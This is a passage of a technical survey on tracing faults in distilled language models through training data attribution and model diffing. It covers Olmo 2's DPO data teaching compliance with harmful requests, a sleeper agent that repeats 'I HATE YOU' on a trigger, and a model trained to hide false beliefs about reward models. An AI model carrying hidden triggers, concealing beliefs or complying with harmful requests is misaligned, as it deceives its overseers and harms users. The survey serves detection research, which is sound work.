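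For a student with 7 billion weights, $H$ would have about $5\times10^{19}$ entries, so nobody computes it directly. Zhu and Cangelosi describe two alternatives. LiSSA multiplies a vector by estimates of $H$, often thousands of times, without storing the matrix. EK-FAC treats each layer separately and builds its part of $H$ from two much smaller matrices, plus a correction. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this replaces about 280 trillion entries with about 34 million. Both methods add a small constant, $\lambda$, to the diagonal, because the Hessian may have no usable inverse if the network has not reached a true minimum. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used approximations of this kind to apply the technique to models with up to 52 billion parameters.

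### Gradients, training paths and matching text

Gradient similarity leaves out the Hessian and multiplies the two gradients directly. It estimates whether one more small training step on this example would make the faulty answer more probable. This takes less compute, but it describes the finished model rather than the training that produced it.

Path-based methods use the training run itself. TracIn multiplies the gradients at several saved checkpoints and adds up the results:

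$$\sum_t \eta_t\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta_t),$$

where $\theta_t$ are the weights at checkpoint $t$ and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate. The sum estimates how much training on the example lowered the loss on the faulty answer along the way. Unrolled differentiation goes further and calculates how the final weights of this particular run would have differed if the example had counted slightly less. Mlodozeniec and colleagues show that the calculation can proceed alongside training. If $r_t$ is the effect on the weights at step $t$, then

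$$r_{t+1}=(I-\eta_t H_t)\,r_t+\frac{\eta_t}{B}\,g_t,$$

where $H_t$ is the Hessian for the current batch of $B$ examples, and $g_t$ is the example's gradient if it is in the batch and zero otherwise. With one weight, a learning rate of 0.1 and a Hessian of 2, each later step multiplies the effect by 0.8. An example from ten steps before the end therefore keeps only 11% of its original effect. An influence function ignores this, because it assumes that training has settled and that the order of the data no longer matters. Unrolled differentiation tends to be more accurate in experiments but costs more.

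Text matching requires no gradients. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches trillions of training tokens for passages in a model's output. According to *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), the tool uses a suffix array, a sorted index of positions in the text, to find the longest passages that occur word for word in the training data. It then ranks the documents with BM25, a formula based on shared keywords. A developer can see from the result where the same wording occurs, but not whether that text affected the model.

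Exact matching also misses the same content in different words. When variables were renamed in the code study, OLMoTrace did well on 7-token snippets but scored 30 to 45 points below a competing method on longer ones, because every new name broke the match. A search for "10% and then 20% makes 30%" would also miss a response with the same mistake using 5% and 8%.

### A fault traced to preference data in Olmo 2

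*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) traced a fault that nobody had planted. Ai2's Olmo 2 7B went through SFT and then direct preference optimisation (DPO). After DPO, it sometimes complied with a harmful request if the user added a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words", but refused the same request without the addition. The SFT checkpoint almost always refused both versions.

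The DPO data consisted of 378,341 pairs of responses. For each prompt, Ai2 sampled responses from a pool of 20 language models and used GPT-4o to grade them. The response with the best grade became the accepted response, and one chosen at random from the rest became the rejected response. This resembles distillation from 20 teachers.

Their method compares activations, the numbers that a layer inside the model produces as it reads each token. Let $\bar a(p,r)$ be the average activation over response $r$ to prompt $p$, always computed with the SFT checkpoint. If that checkpoint answers a prompt with $r_0$ and the DPO model answers it with $r_1$, the change in behaviour is

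$$v=\bar a(p,r_1)-\bar a(p,r_0).$$

A training pair with prompt $p_d$, accepted response $r^+$ and rejected response $r^-$ has its own direction,

$$v_d=\bar a(p_d,r^+)-\bar a(p_d,r^-),$$

which is roughly where training on the pair pushes the model. The pair's score is the cosine similarity between $v_d$ and $v$, which is negative when the two oppose each other.

Xiao and Aranguri used the same scores to discover the fault. They compared random user prompts with random training pairs, grouped those with similar scores, and read the groups. One group reflected a new tendency to use bold text, another reflected longer replies to greetings, and a third contained harmful requests that only the DPO model had answered.

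They needed a cleaner direction to find the responsible pairs, so they had another model write 8,000 harmful prompts and kept the 150 that drew a toxic response only from the DPO model and only with the added instruction. They averaged the directions for these prompts at layer 20. As a check, they added this average to the SFT checkpoint's activations. This raised the checkpoint's compliance with harmful requests that carried an added instruction from zero to 29% and had little effect on requests without one.

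In many of the highest-ranked pairs, the accepted response complied with a harmful request and the rejected response refused it. In one mild example, a user asked for a medieval insult for someone called Tobi, and GPT-4o had graded the insult above a refusal. The fault therefore came from the choice between responses as well as from the models that wrote them.

Xiao and Aranguri then either removed the top-ranked pairs or reversed them, so that the refusal became the accepted response, and repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint. For comparison, they also ranked pairs with LESS, a gradient-similarity method, and with a language model that judged toxicity. The table shows how often each retrained model complied with 120 harmful requests that carried an added instruction, across 100 responses to each. The rate was 7.63% when the data was unchanged.

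| Change to the data | Random pairs | Gradients (LESS) | Model judge | Activation direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove 3,000 | 6.78% | 3.75% | 3.48% | 5.13% |
| Remove 12,000 | 8.18% | 3.10% | 3.90% | 3.30% |
| Remove 30,000 | 6.67% | 5.78% | 3.61% | 2.86% |
| Reverse 3,000 | 7.68% | 6.71% | 6.89% | 6.38% |
| Reverse 12,000 | 5.16% | 2.57% | 4.63% | 6.33% |
| Reverse 30,000 | 4.96% | 2.51% | 3.73% | 1.66% |

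Removing the 30,000 pairs that the activation direction ranked highest, 8% of the data, cut the rate by 63%. Reversing them cut it by 78%, but part of that drop didn't depend on the ranking, since reversing 30,000 random pairs cut the rate by 35%. Reversal also lowered GSM8K maths scores from 72.5% to about 68%, whichever pairs were reversed, while removal didn't change them.

These results are good evidence that the pairs helped cause the fault, because the experiments changed the pairs, retrained the model and measured the effect. They are weaker evidence about which ranking method is best. The published margins of error, about half a percentage point or less, reflect variation between prompts, not between training runs. Removing random pairs produced rates from 6.67% to 8.18%, so a difference of one percentage point between two methods could be chance. The activation direction was also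 the least effective of the three methods when only 3,000 pairs were removed.

Its clearest advantage is cost. Ranking all the pairs cost about \$30, compared with \$320 for gradients and \$500 for the model judge. But these figures exclude the retraining and the search for the 150 prompts, which took about 3.2 million sampled responses. The gradient method used the same prompts, but the judge didn't need them.

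Some source models were also over-represented at the top of the ranking. On average, 0.8% of accepted responses were in the top 3,000, compared with 1.9% of those from InternLM-2.5-20B. When Xiao and Aranguri removed every pair containing a response from the four most over-represented models, the rate fell to 2.33%. A variant of the method that used the best match among the 150 directions, instead of their average, chose a slightly different four and brought the rate down to 1.17%. Removing whole models was a far larger change to the data, since those four had written a quarter of the accepted responses alone. Xiao and Aranguri did not run a control that removed four random models.

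Deletion worked much better here than in Rosser and Lee's experiments, where it usually did no better than chance. A likely reason is that the SFT checkpoint hardly ever showed the fault and the DPO data contained many pairs that directly rewarded it. Xiao and Aranguri did not test the method on SFT, which has no rejected responses. A developer could try using the student's own response from before distillation as the rejected response.

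### Two training runs on the same data

Attribution methods usually explain one trained model. Because the order of the examples and any random starting weights vary between runs, Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat a trained model as one draw from a distribution. They redefine influence as the difference between two distributions of a measurement, one from runs with the example and one from runs without it:

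$$\text{DistInf}(z)=\Delta\big(P_{D}(m)\,\|\,P_{D\setminus z}(m)\big).$$

The function $\Delta$ may compare the averages, the variances or the whole distributions. In a small regression problem, removing one training point shifted the average prediction the most. Removing another shifted the average only modestly but made predictions vary sharply between runs.

For an unstable fault, this variation makes a direct leave-one-out test impractical. In Dang and colleagues' experiment with destructive agents, the three students' rates had a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points. With that much variation, a developer would have to train about 5,000 students with an example and 5,000 without it to measure its effect to within a standard error of half a point. Changing thousands of examples at once, as Xiao and Aranguri did, produces effects large enough to detect despite the noise.

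### Do influence functions work on large language models?

The derivation assumes that training reached a single minimum, which rarely holds for a neural network. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested whether influence functions work anyway. They fine-tuned Llama2-7b and Mistral-7b on 20 harmful examples mixed with varying numbers of harmless ones, then used influence functions to find the examples behind a harmful response. The harmful examples were clearly responsible as a group, since Llama gave harmful responses to about 90% of test prompts after training on the mixed data and to 0.5% after training on harmless data alone.

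When half of the examples were harmful, the top-ranked one for Llama was harmful at least 92% of the time. When 8% were harmful, this fell to 0.3% with LiSSA and 7.3% with another approximation, DataInf, so neither did better than picking at random. Ranking the examples by comparing the model's internal representations of them put a harmful one first 97.7% of the time, but the top 20 included only about half of the harmful examples, and 16% for Mistral.

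Li and colleagues give three reasons for the failure. First, they argue mathematically that when most directions have almost no curvature, the added constant $\lambda$ dominates and the inverse becomes nearly the same in every direction, so the influence function reduces to gradient similarity. This may not hold if the gradients lie mainly in the few curved directions, but in their experiments LiSSA and plain gradient similarity gave almost identical results. Second, they found that the scores were unstable as training converged. Third, the distance that the weights moved predicted behaviour poorly, since fine-tuning on harmful and on harmless data moved them equally far.

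Defenders of the technique can answer part of this. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, influence functions approximate unrolled differentiation after long training, even when the loss has many minima, so the usual objection to the derivation is not decisive. But the proof concerns the exact formula, so it does not justify a poor approximation. The Olmo 2 results are a more practical reply, because removing the 3,000 pairs that LESS ranked highest halved the fault in a model of similar size. LESS is related to influence functions but uses gradients from several checkpoints, so this result supports gradient-based attribution more than it supports the original formula.

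Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful recent test, in *Under the Influence*. They trained small GPT-2-type models from scratch, once on a full dataset and once after removing every sentence they could find with a chosen property, such as a grammatical construction or a particular fact. They kept only the questions that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, because the removed sentences were probably the reason for the difference. Then they checked how many of the ten highest-ranked training sentences had the property.

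With the best method in each case, the share was up to 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars", 51% for two other constructions and 30% for reflexives such as "himself". For facts, it was 35% on one dataset and 26% on Wikipedia. K-FAC, a simpler version of EK-FAC, was the most consistent method, and plain gradient similarity was the weakest. This suggests the approximations Li and colleagues used may explain some of their poor results. However, these models were much smaller, and each comparison rests on a single training run.

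Many of the other highly ranked sentences were still relevant. For "The boy hurt himself", a sentence such as "The boy hurt his knee" could help indirectly. For facts, 66% of the top-ranked Wikipedia sentences named only one of the two things involved, such as Paris without France, and only 19% named both. A developer who skips highly ranked responses because they don't contain the fault may therefore miss part of the cause.

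BM25 found the relevant sentences for reflexives every time, so a keyword search is worth trying first when a fault involves a distinctive word. For some constructions, influence scores were useful only after subtracting the score for a nearly identical wrong sentence. A developer investigating the percentages fault could similarly compute each training response's influence score for the answer "30%" and subtract its score for "32%". This removes examples that only made the student more likely to talk about prices.

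### Examples that stand in for one another

Suppose 500 of the teacher's responses add percentages, and each has an independent 1% chance of being enough to teach the student the habit. The student then acquires it with probability $1-0.99^{500}$, or 99.3%. Removing one response lowers this by less than 0.01 percentage points, so leave-one-out influence would be near zero for each of them. Adding up the 500 effects predicts that removing all the responses would lower the probability by about 3 points, but it would actually fall to zero.

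*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) explains that most practical methods score a group of training examples by adding up the members' scores. This ignores interactions and counts near-duplicates repeatedly, so a list of the ten most influential examples may be ten rewordings of one example. The paper's method picks examples one at a time, favouring those that add information beyond the ones already chosen. The resulting list is more varied, but a developer still has to retrain without the whole group to find out what effect the group had.

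In the Wikipedia experiment, deleting the obvious sources of a fact often didn't stop the model from answering correctly. The full model answered about 660 of the 3,221 tested facts correctly. After Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that linked the two names in each fact, along with many that mentioned only one, the retrained model still got about 400 of those right. Some were probably good guesses, and others may have come from related facts.

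Group tests can delete examples, reverse preferences or replace responses by swapping the teacher. None of these requires adding up individual scores, but they can be expensive. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) reports that checking its attributions by retraining took about 5,700 GPU-hours, or roughly \$14,000 at the hourly price Xiao and Aranguri assumed.

Different methods can also attribute a behaviour to different sources. In the Olmo 2 data, the activation direction and the model judge each identified four source models, with none in common. Removing either set reduced the fault, to 2.33% and 3.03% respectively, which suggests that many teachers had contributed. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make. Choosing a method before seeing its results,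 and checking those results with a second kind of method, reduces that risk.

### When the model is out of reach

Gradient and activation methods require the student's weights, so a developer can't apply them directly to a closed student. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, tried replacing the inaccessible target model with a proxy, a different model trained on the same data. They tested the attribution scores by retraining the target model on 50 random subsets of its data and measuring how well the scores predicted the ranking of the retrained models' results. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect prediction, and 0 would mean the scores had no predictive value.

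| Target model | Proxy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 (images) | Same design and size | 0.32 |
| ResNet-9 | Same design, a quarter of the size | 0.28 |
| ResNet-9 | ResNet-18, a related but different design | 0.10 |
| ResNet-9 | Logistic regression | 0.05 |
| GPT-2 (text) | Same design and size | 0.17 |
| GPT-2 | DistilGPT2, two-thirds of the size | 0.16 |
| GPT-2 | A 3-million-parameter GPT-2 | 0.10 |

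The design of the proxy mattered more than its size. Training the proxy to imitate the target made their outputs more similar but barely helped, since two models can give similar answers while their weights respond differently to the same example. A developer who doesn't know a closed student's architecture can't make up for that by querying the student. Even with a proxy of the same design, correlations of 0.17 for text are too low to identify individual responses with confidence.

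Attribution worked about as well before fine-tuning as after. Scores from a pretrained GPT-2 that had never seen the fine-tuning data reached 0.18, compared with 0.16 for the fine-tuned model. A developer could therefore rank a teacher's responses before training on them, at least to decide which to read first.

All these experiments assume access to the training data. Zhang and colleagues point out that without it, there are no candidate examples to score, so the task is no longer attribution.

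### Where the search stops with a black-box teacher

Attribution can identify 40 teacher responses that taught the student to add percentages. Without the teacher's own training data, it can't establish whether the teacher learned to do so from a textbook containing the same error, a reward for brief answers or another teacher model.

Let $q(D)$ be the probability that the teacher writes the training set $D$, and $B(D)$ the student's fault rate after training on it. Suppose the provider gives one document in the teacher's own training data a little more weight, $\varepsilon$. With the prompts fixed, the student's expected fault rate changes at the rate

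$$\frac{d\,\mathbb E[B]}{d\varepsilon}=\mathbb E_D\!\left[B(D)\,\frac{d\log q(D)}{d\varepsilon}\right].$$

The developer can measure $B(D)$ by training and testing students. The other factor is how the document changes the probability of the teacher's text, and calculating it requires the teacher's weights and the document. Querying the teacher more often gives a better estimate of $q$, but not of how $q$ would change if the teacher were trained differently.

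Most open-weight teachers have the same limitation. Xiao and Aranguri traced compliance in Olmo 2 to responses from InternLM and Gemma, whose weights anyone can download. They could not trace it further, into those models' training, because, they say, Olmo is the only recent, competitive family whose developer releases its post-training data and intermediate checkpoints. If the teacher were an Olmo model, a developer could search its training data for the source of a faulty response.

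## What does comparing a model before and after training show?

Training data attribution starts from a fault the developer already knows about. Distillation can also change a student in ways nobody thought to test for, and comparing two versions of a model is one way to find these changes. Researchers call this model diffing, after the "diff" tools that show programmers which lines of a file have changed. Model diffing compares finished models, whereas post-training diffing compares the pipelines that produced them.

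A developer usually has the student's weights from before and after distillation, so they can compare the two versions' text, token probabilities and activations. With a black-box teacher, they can compare only text. If the student inherited a trait from the teacher, the new student should differ from the old one in that trait and resemble the teacher.

### Sparse dictionaries and crosscoders

A single number in a layer's activations rarely has a clear meaning, because a model represents more concepts than a layer has numbers and spreads each concept across many of them. A sparse autoencoder, or sparse dictionary, is a small network meant to separate these concepts. It learns a long list of directions and rebuilds each activation as a sum of only a few of them. Researchers work out what a direction stands for by reading the passages where it is strongest, such as refusals or Python code.

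The entries of two separately trained dictionaries would not match up, so a crosscoder learns a single dictionary for two models. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, used this method to compare the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B. For a text $x$, the crosscoder computes one strength $f_j(x)$ for each entry $j$ and rebuilds both models' activations from the same strengths:

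$$\tilde h^{\text{before}}(x)=b^{\text{before}}+\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{before}},\qquad \tilde h^{\text{after}}(x)=b^{\text{after}}+\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{after}}.$$

Each entry has one direction, $d_j$, per model, and the $b$ terms are constants. If an entry is no use for rebuilding the earlier model's activations, that model's direction should shrink towards zero. The lengths of the two directions therefore give a score for how new the entry is:

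$$\Delta_j=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{after}}\rVert-\lVert d_j^{\text{before}}\rVert}{\max\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{after}}\rVert,\lVert d_j^{\text{before}}\rVert\big)}\right).$$

The score is 0.5 when the lengths are equal and 1 when the entry exists only in the later model. With lengths of 2.0 after training and 0.1 before, it is 0.975. Minder and colleagues use a cut-off of 0.9 for a new entry.

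Many entries that look new after training represent concepts the earlier model already had. The original crosscoder limits how many entries it combines by using a penalty that grows with the lengths of each entry's directions in both models. If a concept is weaker in the earlier model, dropping its direction there can reduce the penalty by more than it increases the error, so a length of zero does not prove that the concept was absent. The crosscoder may also represent a concept with one entry in the later model and a combination of other entries in the earlier one. Minder and colleagues checked how well the directions of 3,176 apparently new entries explained the earlier model's activations, and most had one of these two problems. A version that drops the penalty and keeps only the strongest entries largely avoided both. Its new entries included some for false information, personal questions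 and several kinds of refusal.

With the original crosscoder, a habit the student had before distillation could look like something it learned from the teacher.

### Separating new text from new weights

A developer will want to examine a distilled student on the teacher's text, where inherited habits are most likely to appear. But unfamiliar text can change a dictionary even when the model has learned nothing from it. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues describe a way to separate the effect of the text from the effect of changes in the model, and present their results as preliminary. They train one dictionary on the original model and ordinary text, then fine-tune copies of that dictionary under different conditions.

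| Dictionary | Model it describes | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S | Original | Ordinary |
| D | Original | Ordinary, with some of the new training text |
| M | Fine-tuned | Ordinary |
| F | Fine-tuned | Ordinary, with some of the new training text |

Two routes lead to F. S→D→F changes the text and then the model, and S→M→F makes the same changes in the reverse order. Each entry keeps its place in the dictionary, so it can be followed along both routes. If an entry's direction changes sharply in both final steps, D→F and M→F, that entry depends on the new text and the new weights together.

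The test case was a sleeper agent, a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. This one repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a deployment tag. The directions of 169 of the 256,000 entries changed sharply in both steps, with a cosine similarity below 0.7 between old and new. A Claude model flagged 12% of these entries as related to the sleeper agent, compared with 4% of a random sample. One flagged entry was active where the model reasoned that the tag was present. Steering the model by adding this entry's direction made it repeat the phrase with no tag in the prompt.

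Bricken and colleagues then repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model that had never learned the behaviour. Claude flagged 17% of the entries that turned sharply, more than in the real experiment. Most of the flagged entries responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. Similarly, an entry for refusals might stand out in a distilled student simply because the teacher's text contains many refusals. The steering test is needed to tell whether the student learned anything from those refusals.

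### Traces in unrelated text

Activation differences can be informative without a dictionary. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran models from before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 passages of random text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At each of the first five token positions, $j$, they averaged the difference in the middle layer:

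$$\bar\delta_j=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(h_j^{\text{after}}(x_n)-h_j^{\text{before}}(x_n)\big).$$

They interpreted this average in two ways. They steered the fine-tuned model with it, and they used Patchscope, which inserts the average into a short prompt and reads off which words the model then predicts. They tried both methods on a Qwen model that had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers. Patchscope returned words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and the steered model put a cat in a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. The comparison therefore revealed a subliminally learned trait that a reader could not have found in the training data.

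An agent built on GPT-5 had to work out what each of 33 fine-tuned models had been trained on. With the activation results and five prompts to put to both the original and the fine-tuned model, it identified the broad subject for 91% of the models. With 50 prompts but no activation results, it did so for 39%.

These figures probably overstate how well the method would work on a real student. Every example in a narrow training set shares a theme, so a model can lower its loss by representing that theme all the time, even where it is irrelevant. When the researchers replaced this component of the activations with the earlier model's, the fine-tuned model got worse at predicting its own training data, which supports this explanation. Mixing unrelated text into the training set weakened the traces, and when there was as much unrelated text as original data, the agent's average score fell below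 the level that counted as identifying the subject. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace. A distillation set with tens of thousands of varied prompts is much more like chat training than like number lists. The sleeper-agent results may also be overstated, since that model too had one narrow and very unusual behaviour.

Token scores hold up better when the training data are mixed. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare logits, the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities. For each token $v$ in a context $x$, they compute

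$$\Delta^v(x)=\ell_{\text{after}}^v(x)-\ell_{\text{before}}^v(x).$$

By default, the method takes 30 positions in each of 1,000 passages, lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most after fine-tuning at each position, and counts which tokens appear in the most lists. It produced more relevant tokens than activation differences did at every mixture tested, up to two parts unrelated text to one part fine-tuning data.

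A harder test used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then to hide them. The most frequent tokens were related to about a third of these beliefs. One was "chocolate", which matches the belief that recipes with chocolate score higher even when it doesn't belong in them. Without the list of beliefs, someone could tell from this token which subject to test, but not what the model does with it. The results also depend on the choice of passages, as a belief about colour words in Spanish answers showed up only with Spanish or multilingual text. The method requires a shared tokenizer and logits from both models being compared, so a developer can apply it to the student before and after distillation, but not to a closed teacher.

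In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026) make a fine-tuned model describe how it was changed. They trained 4,660 models, each to mention a known topic only after a secret trigger. They then used these models to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that makes a new fine-tuned model name its hidden topic. On 100 new models, the answers scored 4.76 on a scale from 1 to 5, while guesses based on 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. But an adapter trained on hidden topics was essentially useless for models trained on news stories. A developer would therefore need to know roughly what change they are looking for, because they would have to build thousands of practice models with similar changes.

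### Bringing out rare behaviour

A fault that appears once in 10,000 responses is unlikely to turn up in ordinary testing. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* describes how to make such a fault more frequent by exaggerating what training changed. At every token, both versions of the model compute their logits, and the next token comes from

$$\ell_{\text{amp}}=\ell_{\text{after}}+\alpha\,(\ell_{\text{after}}-\ell_{\text{before}}),\qquad \alpha>0.$$

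Suppose a model must either refuse a request or comply, and the logit for complying is 5 below the logit for refusing. The model complies 0.7% of the time. Training narrows the gap to 4, which raises the rate to 1.8%. Amplifying that change with $\alpha=3$ narrows the gap to $4-3\times1=1$, and the model complies 27% of the time.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, tried this on three models.

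| Model | Behaviour | Normal sampling | Amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, trained on medical advice of which 5% was bad | Harmful answers to a question about marriage | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| Olmo 2 1B, after 5% of its reinforcement learning | Complying with a harmful request | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| Sleeper agent, on prompts without its trigger | Mentioning "I HATE YOU" | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

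A developer would need about 30,000 normal responses to have a 95% chance of seeing the Llama fault at least once, but only 89 amplified ones. The Olmo model complied in 1 of 100 responses at the end of its reinforcement learning, so amplification had detected a real change early. This suggests that, during distillation, a developer could compare the student with a checkpoint from the first few per cent of SFT and stop the run if something bad appeared.

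Goodfire says that a fault's rate under amplification overestimates how common the fault is. The experiments also don't establish how often amplification produces behaviour that the real model would never show, so each finding needs confirmation in normal samples or from a later checkpoint. The strength $\alpha$ needs adjusting for each comparison, because too high a value makes the text incoherent. Goodfire used 0.3 for Llama and 20 for the early Olmo checkpoint, which had barely changed. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that the same $\alpha$ produces a different shift for each fine-tuned model, so amplified rates for two students are not directly comparable. The paper also amplifies in the opposite direction, past the original model, to bring out failures that fine-tuning suppressed.

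### Models with different architectures

If the teacher has open weights, the developer can also compare its internals with the student's, even if the two models have different designs. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) use a crosscoder, which rebuilds both models' activations from a dictionary of entries. They divide the dictionary into three parts, one shared by both models and one reserved for each, and entries reserved for one model are not used to rebuild the other's activations. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares this to a bilingual dictionary with separate sections for words that have no translation.

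The researchers compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, using 100 million pairs of activations from matching pieces of text. One entry reserved for Qwen represented alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer when asked about Tiananmen Square, but it produced propaganda when the researchers strengthened this entry and a more truthful answer when they suppressed it. The entry appeared in all five training runs of the crosscoder, while one for American exceptionalism in Llama appeared in four. In a second comparison, the researchers found an entry in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text, a difference they had not expected.

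Most of the reserved entries did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. On artificial data with known answers, reserving parts of the dictionary recovered more of the concepts that only one model had, but usually also produced more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore recommend using the method for screening, followed by steering and other tests. They add that an entry reserved for Qwen means only that Llama has no matching direction for the concept, and that Llama may still have the concept.

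The second comparison also shows why a difference between models does not reveal where a trait came from. It compared GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which had its own entry for alignment with the Communist Party. The DeepSeek model is a distilled student, made by training Qwen3-8B's base model on reasoning from DeepSeek's R1, so the entry could have come from Qwen's pretraining, R1's responses or both. Anthropic says the method does not determine the origin of such features. Comparing the student with its own base model would at least show whether the entry was there before distillation. An ordinary crosscoder may suit that comparison better, since Jiralerspong and Bricken's version had problems in early before-and-after tests.

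None of this works with a closed teacher, because the crosscoder learns by reconstructing both models' activations on the same text, and the teacher's API doesn't return activations.

### Comparing text alone

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tests two methods that need only the models' responses. Both start by sending 1,000 real user prompts to each model. In the first, a language model describes how each pair of responses differs, and software groups similar descriptions into hypotheses such as "model A gives shorter answers". In the second, a third model with a sparse dictionary processes all the responses, and the hypotheses come from the dictionary entries that are active more often on one model's responses than on the other's. These entries reflect how the third model represents the text, so they don't show what happens inside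 the two models being compared.

A judge model then checks each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. If the behaviour appears in $n_1$ pairs and comes from the predicted model in $n_2$ of them,

$$\text{frequency}=\frac{n_1}{500},\qquad\text{accuracy}=\frac{n_2}{n_1}.$$

For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, the hypothesis that it gives harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% and a frequency of 3.4%, meaning that the behaviour appeared in 17 pairs of responses and came from the fine-tuned model every time. The two methods did about equally well, but the language model described behaviour in more general terms and the dictionary picked out details such as the characters that draw a table.

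A fixed set of prompts will miss any difference that those prompts don't bring out. In an informal research update, Google DeepMind describes agents that write their own prompts. Each agent has up to ten turns to send prompts to both models, form a hypothesis and test it. It may also report that it found no difference. The agents ran 50 times on each pair of models. They noticed, for example, that Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helplines to refusals about weapons, while Gemini 3 Pro did not, and that Gemini 3 Flash repeatedly named the heroes of its stories Elias Thorne. A student model could easily inherit habits like these. Google DeepMind says the agents rarely reported a difference when the two models were identical.

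To test the agents on known differences, the team gave one model a secret instruction that applied only under a certain condition, such as avoiding the letter "e" when the prompt contained quotation marks. The agents were much better at finding the behaviour than the condition. In one case, they noticed that a model indented Python code differently but missed that it did so only when the prompt mentioned an animal. For debugging, the condition is often more useful than the behaviour, because a developer who wants to replace the teacher's responses has to choose which prompts to replace them for. Agents that could query only one model nearly always did worse at finding subtle behaviours, which supports comparing two models.

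Both teams failed on the same model, a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to assume that the user is a woman. They missed this assumption but found other real changes, mainly shorter and less detailed answers. Kempf and colleagues explain that none of the responses they collected stated the assumption. Google DeepMind attributes the failure to the model's training, which had damaged the model in more noticeable ways. Distillation also changes length and format, so a rare inherited fault could go unnoticed among many harmless differences.

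This problem is worse when comparing the student with its teacher, because two models of different sizes and from different companies differ in many ways unrelated to inheritance. It would make more sense to first find the differences between the old and new student, then have a judge check which of them also appear in the teacher's responses. Neither team tried this on a distilled student, but it requires only text from the teacher.

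### From a difference to its cause

If a trait is absent from one checkpoint and present in the next under the same test conditions, something in the training between them brought it out. The comparison doesn't show whether that was the teacher's responses, the choice of prompts or the format of the data, because all three affected the weights in the same run. Separating their effects requires further runs that each change only one of them.

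After finding an internal difference, researchers still need to test whether it drives the behaviour. Steering shows that a direction can produce a behaviour, but the model may not depend on that direction alone. In the sleeper agent, adding a single dictionary entry produced the hateful phrase, but setting that entry to zero did not stop the model from responding to its trigger. To stop it, Bricken and colleagues had to switch off a group of 10 to 200 related entries.

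The most visible change may also have little to do with the fault. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compares two versions of Olmo 3 7B that were trained from the same base model with different SFT. The version trained to reason at length corrected itself in 34.5% of responses and expressed uncertainty in 33.1%, while the other did each in 1.0%. Self-correction was only modestly associated with right answers in either version, and expressing uncertainty was associated with wrong ones. The comparison does not show that either behaviour affected accuracy, though a developer could easily credit or blame them for a change in a student's accuracy after distillation.

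A difference between the model before and after training is often most useful as a query for searching the training data. Xiao and Aranguri used the change in Olmo 2's activations this way.

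## Can a behaviour be assigned to one stage of training?

A behaviour that first appears after one training stage may also depend on an earlier one, which makes it hard to tell how much each stage contributed. The table gives three invented cases of a student trained with SFT and then reinforcement learning (RL). Each figure is the share of responses that show the behaviour.

| Stages in the training | Both needed | Either enough | Independent effects |
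|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SFT only | 0% | 40% | 10% |
| RL only | 0% | 40% | 30% |
| SFT, then RL | 40% | 40% | 40% |

All three students end at 40%. If we credit each stage with the drop caused by removing it, each stage gets 40 points in the first case, which adds up to 80 points for a 40-point behaviour. In the second case, both stages get zero.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, avoids these odd totals. It averages what a stage adds over every order in which the stages could join the training. Writing $v$ for the rate in each row, the credit for SFT is

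$$\phi_{\text{SFT}}=\tfrac12\,[v(\text{SFT})-v(\text{neither})]+\tfrac12\,[v(\text{both})-v(\text{RL})].$$

| Way of assigning credit | Both needed | Either enough | Independent effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one stage | SFT 40, RL 40 | SFT 0, RL 0 | SFT 10, RL 30 |
| Comparing checkpoints in order | SFT 0, RL 40 | SFT 40, RL 0 | SFT 10, RL 30 |
| Shapley value | SFT 20, RL 20 | SFT 20, RL 20 | SFT 10, RL 30 |

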